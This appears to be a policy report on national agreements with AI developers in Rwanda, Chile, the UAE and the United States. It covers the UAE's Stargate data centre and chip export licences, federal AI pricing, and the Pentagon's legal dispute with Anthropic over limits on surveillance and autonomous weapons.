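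ICTworks, a website about technology in development work, wrote that a fifth of Rwandans lost digital care "overnight" because of decisions in London boardrooms. "Overnight" is an exaggeration, since the service lasted several more weeks. But ICTworks is right that Rwanda was exposed to a failure it had done little to cause. Babylon's worst losses were in America. Its British business was sold and kept treating NHS patients, while Rwanda still had a long contract with a bankrupt supplier.

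The government still had its clinics, health workers and national insurance scheme, so patients could go back to in-person care. It then began redesigning the digital service. It is unclear how much of Babyl's software or patient records the government could reuse.

Rwanda depends much less on Anthropic than it did on Babylon, because Anthropic doesn't employ the clinicians. If Anthropic left, clinics would lose a tool but keep their nurses. The company is more likely to leave because its priorities change than because it goes bankrupt, since a programme that earns almost nothing is easy to cut.

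### OpenAI in the clinics

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a health programme that would start in Rwanda. Rwanda signed with Anthropic a month later. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* describes a joint commitment of $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028. That is $50,000 per clinic, though some of it will be OpenAI's own technology rather than cash. The tools will help health workers with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, according to GeekWire. Babyl, which the Gates Foundation had also supported with $2.2 million, did some of the same work.

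Having two developers in the country gives Rwanda some protection. Officials can compare the products, and neither company can easily raise prices while the other is offering help for free. But Anthropic is working mostly with ministries and their programmers, and OpenAI with clinics, so neither could quickly take over the other's work. Both companies are also American, so one US export order could stop both.

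Money is also a problem. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that the programme came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. A health ministry that has the money to hire more nurses instead can turn down a triage tool it doesn't much like, but one that has lost its aid budget and has no alternative will probably accept the tool on the supplier's terms.

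Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, objected more broadly in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI built in the West often fits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. Bill Gates, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026), counters that AI can be a "gamechanger" where health workers are very scarce.

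Both could be right about Rwanda. Triage software might help an overworked nurse while making it harder for a Kigali company to sell her its own products. The Anthropic agreement's training and credits for local developers are its best answer to Birhane's criticism, because they could lead to Rwandan products. The AI health hub that Rwanda set up in Kigali in 2025 could also help if its staff learn to test models and switch between them.

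### Chile's three pages

Ximena Lincolao, Chile's science minister, signed the memorandum with Sam Altman in San Francisco. El Mercurio obtained the three-page text and described it in an article that Grupo de Diarios América republished as *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The two sides will explore using ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex, and OpenAI's cybersecurity and health products in government. They also plan to train civil servants and support start-ups. The memorandum does not commit either side to investments, minimum purchases or infrastructure in Chile, whereas Singapore got a promise of more than S$300 million.

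Constantin mentions technical advice and mentoring for start-ups, but OpenAI hasn't promised to help a particular number of companies. Lincolao's other recent agreement, with the voice AI company ElevenLabs, is more specific. She says it will give 185 Chilean start-ups access to the company's technology.

The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay to develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Lincolao has said any purchase would go to tender. A tender would be a real safeguard, though OpenAI's staff will have spent months in meetings with the ministry by then.

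Most of the row has been about data. Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy who leads the Frente Amplio party, accused Lincolao of signing behind Chile's back without making clear how the government would protect personal data. *No hay intercambio de datos* (Constanzo, 2026) reports the minister's reply that the memorandum involves no exchange of data and that some of the criticism came from a "lack of understanding". Lincolao is right about the text, which gives OpenAI no access to state databases and leaves the terms for handling data to future contracts. But the better-informed critics are worried about those contracts. In Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), the researcher Claudia López warned that they could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier.

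### Permission to speak

Each side needs the other's written permission before making a public statement about the agreement, except where the law requires one, according to El Ciudadano's *OpenAI Agreement Raises Concerns Over Data Privacy, Costs, and Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Companies often use such clauses to coordinate announcements. Read literally, though, this one means that Lincolao, a Chilean minister, needed an American company's consent to defend her own policy in a newspaper that week. The legal exception helps because Chile's transparency law gives anyone the right to request government documents. A separate clause keeps sensitive information confidential even after the agreement ends.

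Chile's institutions still reacted quickly. Senator Diego Ibáñez asked for the complete text and any annexes, and asked why there had been no tender. The ministry held no tender because it hasn't bought anything, but that doesn't explain why it chose OpenAI.

Deputy Jaime Araya asked the Comptroller General, an independent office that checks whether government acts are legal, to examine whether Lincolao had the power to sign. Within days the office gave the ministry ten working days to send its documents, according to 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026). That made the reply due in early December. Lincolao says the foreign ministry reviewed and authorised the text. A finding against her would have little effect on the document because it is non-binding, but it could make other ministers more careful about signing one.

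### Tools before rules?

Supporters of the agreement see it as a cheap way to fix slow public services. Patricio Cofré, who leads AI work at the consultancy EY in Chile, told El Mercurio that training officials would simplify procedures and improve service, provided there were clear rules on data and measurable results. Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the right-wing UDI party, said some critics seemed to want the state to remain "a pedal-powered tank". Consultants like Cofré stand to gain from government AI projects, but his point about service is fair. If a free course helps an official clear a backlog of applications, the applicants benefit whatever OpenAI's motives are.

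The constitutional lawyer Tomás Jordán objected to the timing. In El Mostrador's *Jordán por acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026), he said the minister had signed without legal protection, because Chile had no AI law and its new rules on personal data were not yet in force. The data objection is weaker than it sounds, because a 1999 data protection law already applied and the new one was due to take effect on 1 December, two weeks after the signing. OpenAI gets no data under the memorandum, so the gap would matter only if the ministry signed a contract before then. The missing AI law is a bigger problem, because Congress has been considering a bill since 2024 and paid projects could easily start before it passes.

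Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a prize-winning Chilean computer scientist, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company "with so little ethics". On the day of the signing, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The case is a good reason to settle the security terms before any public body connects its systems, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would mishandle Chilean data.

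For now the supporters have the better case, because Chile has given up very little. The critics' case is about what happens next, and the state of the science ministry is a reason to worry. CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026) reports that the ministry's undersecretary resigned three days after the signing, following weeks of disagreement with Lincolao over dismissals. The government's spokesman had said that the ministry was not working as hoped. A minister in that position needs good news, which gives OpenAI an advantage, and her officials may struggle to prepare for monthly meetings with a well-staffed company.

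Rwanda and Chile both seem to have got roughly what the developers wanted to offer, which fits the prediction in the Caribbean case about small states negotiating alone. Rwanda chose the health goals, but the tools are mostly Anthropic's ordinary products. The tools named in Chile's agreement come from OpenAI's catalogue. Estonia did better partly because it knew what it wanted from an AI tutor before it chose a supplier. Chile could do something similar, since it has a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries.

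Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence has led work on Latam-GPT, an open-weight model for Latin America. Latam-GPT would probably perform worse than OpenAI's best models on most tasks, but testing both on the same government paperwork would show the ministry which jobs need a frontier model.

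## The Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has fewer people than either Rwanda or Chile, but it got far more from an AI developer than they did. In May 2025 OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi for Stargate UAE, its first data-centre project outside the United States. The UAE could offer money, electricity, land and fast construction, but not the advanced chips, which are American designs. The US government controls who may have them, so the UAE needed separate deals with the companies and the US government.

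### What the UAE could offer

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate's American data centres. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, develops the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It promised residents only access to ChatGPT, which people there were already using, and not the free subscriptions that some news reports described.

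The cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Running constantly at 5 gigawatts, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which few governments could promise to one project. OpenAI later cited energy costs when it paused Stargate UK.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, dates the first land clearing at the site to June 2025, less than a month after the announcement. The National (2025) reported that more than 5,000 workers were on site by December.

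Abu Dhabi had also invested in the companies it wanted to attract. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* notes that its investment fund MGX backed OpenAI's American Stargate venture from the start. MGX also co-led a funding round for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). In a company statement (2025), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to keep matching its Emirati projects with equivalent ones in the United States. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first gigawatt will cost $30 billion. Matching that dollar for dollar would bring the total to $60 billion.

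### The licence from Washington

The UAE needs American permission to import chips for the data centre it is paying for. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats, who oppose the deal, a preliminary agreement in May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 500,000 chips need about a gigawatt, so five years of imports would fill the campus.

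The two governments also agreed to reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). They promised stronger "know-your-customer" checks, which should make it harder for a Chinese company to rent chips it can't buy.

The first licences went only to American companies such as Oracle, and G42 had to wait, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42. Those chips would need about 70 megawatts, so American companies' chips will probably use much of the data centre's first 200 megawatts.

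That approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement doesn't list. G42 says its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, will govern the chips. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the company has also agreed to build a monitoring system so that American officials can check whether anyone is using its clusters in breach of export rules. Outsiders can therefore tell roughly what the safeguards are for, but not whether they are strict enough.

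In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced many of the individual licences with a list. Chips need no licence if the recipient and all end users are on it (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Google and Microsoft. It does not cover state-owned corporations, so the national oil company would still need a licence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) that approval doesn't override other restrictions on who uses the chips and for what.

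G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The department issued the rule without public consultation or a waiting period, as export-control law allows, and could probably tighten it just as quickly.

### What G42 has built

The first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026, but by June the target had slipped to the end of the year. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings for this phase were complete. That was about 18 months after land clearing began, which is fast even with the delay. It is unclear how many chips are running inside. Epoch AI expected the full gigawatt around the start of 2028, but made that estimate before Iran began firing missiles and drones at the UAE.

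Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say that the first phase will stay where it is, with added protection, while the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was keeping the details under review.

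The changes would weaken the UAE's offer of cheap land and fast construction. Reuters couldn't establish what they would cost, but digging into a mountain would probably be slower than building on flat desert.

### Hosting a data centre and controlling a model

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Jason Kwon said in May 2025 that "Infrastructure is destiny" and argued that the company's programme would help countries determine their own future. The infrastructure gives the UAE some power, because it can tax the operators, inspect the buildings, send in the police or cut off the electricity. The UAE also gets construction work and some permanent jobs, though data centres employ few people once they are running.

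None of this gives the UAE control of OpenAI's models. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load a copy of the model's parameters onto chips there. A developer can keep that copy encrypted and release the key only when a chip proves that it is running approved software. If Emirati police took over the building, OpenAI could stop releasing keys, and the police would be unable to read the copy once the servers restarted.

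OpenAI's security policy for its national programme mentions "hardware-backed security" and says that nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval. A state that holds the machines and has plenty of time might still break the encryption. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a risk review before each new model goes to a site, and it states that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. The UAE could therefore host a gigawatt of chips without getting OpenAI's best model on them.

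The UAE will also need American permission again for each new generation of chips, because after about five years chips are usually too slow and use too much power to compete. Access to a model can end while the chips keep running, as happened with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026.

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) divides a country's control over AI into data, computing power, models and "norms", meaning local languages and values. It proposes an index, S = w<sub>D</sub>D + w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>N</sub>N, in which D, C, M and N are scores from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a state that scores 0.1 on models and 0.8 on everything else still gets a fairly high 0.625.

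That number would mean little if the supplier withdrew, because good data and plenty of chips can't replace a missing model. The formula also automatically raises a state's score for models when the state has more data and computing power. This makes sense if the state can train its own models on the chips, but much less sense if OpenAI and Oracle operate them.

The UAE has a fallback that Rwanda lacks. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained the Falcon family of open-weight models, and government agencies can now import chips to run them. Falcon is probably well behind OpenAI's best models, but neither OpenAI nor the US government can switch off a copy that the agencies already have.

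### Has the bargain shifted?

Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts that the UAE will gain bargaining power as foreign companies sink money into the country. The table shows what each side has given since 2024.

| Date | What the Emirati side did | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | G42 had removed its Huawei equipment | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| May 2025 | Agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres and cut AI ties with China | A framework for importing chips |
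| October 2025 | Pledged reciprocal investment | Licences for American companies, but not for G42 |
| November 2025 | Accepted security and reporting conditions | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
| February 2026 | G42 was building the monitoring system | No new permission |
| July 2026 | Had supported the United States in the war with Iran | Licence-free chips for listed users, with an expiry date for G42 |
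| September 2026 | G42 reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies | Nothing yet |

Most of this goes against Vernon's prediction. American demands grew while G42 was building, from removing Chinese equipment to monitoring and now perhaps ownership. According to TNW, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting the talks about a majority stake, and G42 declined to comment. If such a sale went through, Americans would own most of the UAE's leading AI company, even though the project is supposed to increase the country's independence.

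The July rule is the main evidence for the opposite view, because it gave the UAE much easier access to chips after construction had begun. But the Commerce Department attributed the rule to military and commercial ties, including Emirati help in the Iran war. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links it to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The UAE seems to have gained this leverage by being an ally rather than by owning a data centre.

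Vernon's theory fails here partly because the UAE has more money at risk than the foreign investors. A G42 company is putting up the buildings, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, where American authorities could freeze its assets in a serious dispute. Seizing the site would gain the UAE some ageing chips but endanger far larger investments. The UAE also gave up much of its outside option when it agreed to cut AI ties with China.

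The UAE has a stronger bargaining position with OpenAI than with Washington. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are all on the July list, so the UAE could offer later phases to OpenAI's competitors, but it has no alternative source of Nvidia chips.

### Who answers to whom?

Malta's opposition could ask a minister in parliament for the OpenAI agreement, but the UAE has no legal political parties. Its Federal National Council is only advisory, and the rulers appoint half its members. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, chairs both G42 and MGX. He is also the national security adviser and the head of the state's AI council. If the data centre leaked residents' conversations, he would be the official best placed to investigate, even though he chairs the company that built it.

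Most public scrutiny of the deal has come from Washington. Senate Democrats report that a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the US government promised in the July export rule to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify.

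Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, denied that the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. Nobody has established wrongdoing, and the United States had military reasons to favour the UAE anyway. But the overlap makes it hard to know what the UAE gave in exchange for the chips. American politicians are mainly asking whether the deal harms the United States, so their questions do little to help a UAE resident with a complaint.

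### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

OpenAI chose the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, as the first partner in its national programme, which it presented as a way to spread "democratic AI". OpenAI's definition of the term includes people's freedom to choose how they use AI and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* cites Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on the UAE's arbitrary detentions and lack of independent media. One critic it quotes expects existing limits on speech to apply to OpenAI. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* adds that the state already uses AI to monitor its critics. These objections concern the country's record and don't show that OpenAI has helped with surveillance.

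The evidence about censorship is more direct. In February 2026 Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported that the two companies were adapting ChatGPT to the local Arabic dialect, possibly with restrictions on content. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is only one person's account, but a chatbot built to do this would not meet OpenAI's own definition.

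The global version of ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, adapted to local law. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, it would notify users when content breaks the rules. This is better than silent censorship because users learn that something is missing, but they would get no such warning if the adapted version gave the government's view as its answer.

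Kwon defended working with undemocratic governments in an interview for WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, calling it a bet that "engagement is better than containment". He argued that such partnerships could help these governments become more liberal. A data centre seems unlikely to do that, particularly if OpenAI adjusts its product to the government's laws. OpenAI has a more convincing case that the UAE would otherwise have bought more from China, but that concerns American influence rather than democracy. Kwon's bet would be easier to judge if OpenAI published which subjects it restricts in the UAE and how often the government asks for users' conversations.

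## US federal purchases and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government decides how many chips the UAE can import, and it is also a large customer of the AI developers. It has a stronger bargaining position than any other buyer in these cases because several developers compete for its business and, as their home state, it can punish suppliers as well as stop buying from them. Competition has brought federal agencies very low prices. In 2026 the government also tried to punish Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

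### One dollar for a whole agency

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA) to supply their products to federal agencies for $1. Google and xAI soon offered theirs for less than 50 cents. Each price covered a whole organisation, whatever its size.

*GSA OneGov Initiative*, a flyer from Anthropic's reseller Carahsoft, describes the limits of Anthropic's offer. Civilian departments, the courts and Congress were eligible, but the armed forces were not. The offer included only the Haiku and Sonnet models, not Opus, Anthropic's most capable line at the time. It expired on 10 August 2026, although many agencies had stopped using Claude in February on President Trump's orders.

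These offers gave the developers much the same opening that Palantir got from its £1 NHS contract, though no emergency justified them. A small AI company could hardly match a price of $1, so the offers favoured developers with rich investors. But because several developers made them at once, an agency could try rival products side by side for a few dollars.

### From a flat price to a charge for use

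OpenAI's September 2026 agreement waives the usual $15 monthly fee per user, halves the price of usage and requires no minimum commitment. It runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028.

Under the $1 offer, an agency paid the same amount however much its staff used ChatGPT, but now its bill depends on use. Let N be the number of users and u the average value of each user's monthly usage, in dollars at list prices. An agency would pay 12N(15 + u) a year without the agreement, and pays 12N × u/2, or 6Nu, with it.

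The table shows the yearly bill for an agency with 10,000 users. The usage levels and a rival's flat fee of $30 per user per month are invented.

| Usage per user per month, at list prices | Rival's flat fee | OpenAI at list prices | OpenAI under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (occasional questions) | $3.6 million | $3.0 million | $0.6 million |
| $60 (daily drafting and analysis) | $3.6 million | $9.0 million | $3.6 million |
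| $200 (software agents working through files) | $3.6 million | $25.8 million | $12.0 million |

An agency whose staff ask a few questions a week gets a very good deal. If it then uses AI agents on its case files, its bill rises twentyfold with the same number of staff. The bottom row probably overstates the advantage of the flat fee, since a supplier would limit such heavy use or raise its price.

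Usage-based charges are also harder to budget for. Federal officials may not spend more than the fixed sum Congress gives their agency, so an agency that underestimates its usage might have to restrict its AI assistants before the year ends. OpenAI offers spending controls and usage estimates to help prevent this.

When the discount ends, the bill always more than doubles, from 6Nu to 12N(15 + u). In the bottom row, it would rise from $12.0 million to $25.8 million. The agency could leave without paying a penalty, but by 2029 it may have spent two years adapting its agents to OpenAI's models.

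OpenAI reports that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT, and that the new offer makes about 23 million eligible. Access is a weak measure of adoption, as the Estonian schools showed. OpenAI also gives examples of savings, which it selected itself, though some may well be real. It says, for instance, that Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes.

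Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* that a lack of transparency keeps people from knowing how safe their information is. GSA replied that it makes sure officials document and review uses of AI. Google told the same publication that it doesn't disclose how particular agencies use its products and leaves disclosure to the agencies.

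### The Pentagon's first contract with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, bought AI separately and on different terms. Much of what is publicly known about its dispute with Anthropic comes from a lawsuit. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts neither side disputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

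American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military customers some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

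These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic delivered a finished model, and the Pentagon or its contractors ran it. The company could not see what they typed, change the model or shut it down.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two about surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon official Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email for three months. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

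Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

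Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, giving a different reason for each limit. Anthropic thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and it had offered to help improve them. The company also objected to surveillance that the law allows. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei said the Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

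He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pursuing an alternative to Anthropic. Michael had called OpenAI's Sam Altman the day after the meeting, and they had a rough framework within a day, according to a New York Times account cited in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*.

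### A label meant for saboteurs

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

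In 2010, Congress feared that foreign suppliers could hide something harmful in military computer systems, so it created the power to exclude a "supply chain risk". Michael's four-page memo justifying the use of that power against Anthropic is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

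Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that he feared sabotage from a company he was about to sign with, though he may have thought an agreement would remove the risk.

Anthropic could have borne the loss of the Pentagon's own business, because $200 million over two years is small next to its other revenue. The ban on dealing with military contractors was much worse. The company told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it in alarm. In the bargaining formula, the government worsened Anthropic's outside option by threatening its sales to everyone else.

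### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, the district court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

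The finding of retaliation depends on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to sign. The timing doesn't settle this, because the refusal and the public statement came on the same day. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government's case, since he tied it to a contract term and did not ask for silence. But Michael's memo supports Anthropic's, because it lists the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

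The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

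The wording of the two laws partly explains the different results. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and covers manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. An American company with strong views about its product fits the wording of the 2018 law more easily.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block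 US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it can't forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. An aircraft manufacturer could use Claude for its payroll but not in software it builds for the air force. The effect may be wider in practice. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

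Neither ruling is likely to be final. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal in the California case. In October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the judges had not decided whether to rehear the case.

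### Dropping Claude and wanting Mythos

On 5 March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September its chief technology officer said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

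The Pentagon, one of the world's largest organisations, replaced an AI supplier on its classified networks in about seven months. Britain's Ministry of Defence, however, said the difficulty of replacing Palantir was one reason not to hold a competition. A model is probably easier to replace than the software that organises an army's data. The Pentagon also had unusual advantages, including money, its own engineers and other developers eager for the work. On 1 May it had announced agreements with seven other AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. There is no public information on what the move cost or whether it disrupted any operations.

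Other parts of the government were seeking closer ties with Anthropic at the same time. In April the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. News reports cited in the California ruling said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said the White House was treating Anthropic as both a risk and a necessity. The day before that report, Hegseth had told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

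Anthropic signed Trump's safety accord four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. At the start of December, it had a working relationship with the White House but was excluded from the Pentagon's ordinary business, and it was still in court with both.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on 28 February and added to them on 2 March. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims that the contract has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements.

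| | Anthropic before the dispute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permits many military and intelligence uses | Permits "all lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
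| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon or its contractors control | In the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the company can check | Nothing directly | Its filters and security-cleared staff can look for misuse |

The disagreement over surveillance involves hypothetical cases like this one: a Pentagon office could buy location records for a million American phones from a data broker and ask a model to list everyone who attended a protest. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought phone location data, and said it didn't need a warrant to do so. The practice may therefore be lawful, although OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, who took part in the talks, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for it.

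The contract as first published banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. Understanding AI noted that the government could argue that buying records in bulk is not "unconstrained." It added that every law the clause cites was already in force when the NSA secretly collected millions of Americans' phone records, a program Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

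The 2 March addition deals with the phone example much better. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

The new clause covers only intentional surveillance, so an office that buys the same records to look for foreign spies might claim it is tracking the Americans in them by accident. The clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as allowing whatever the law allows.

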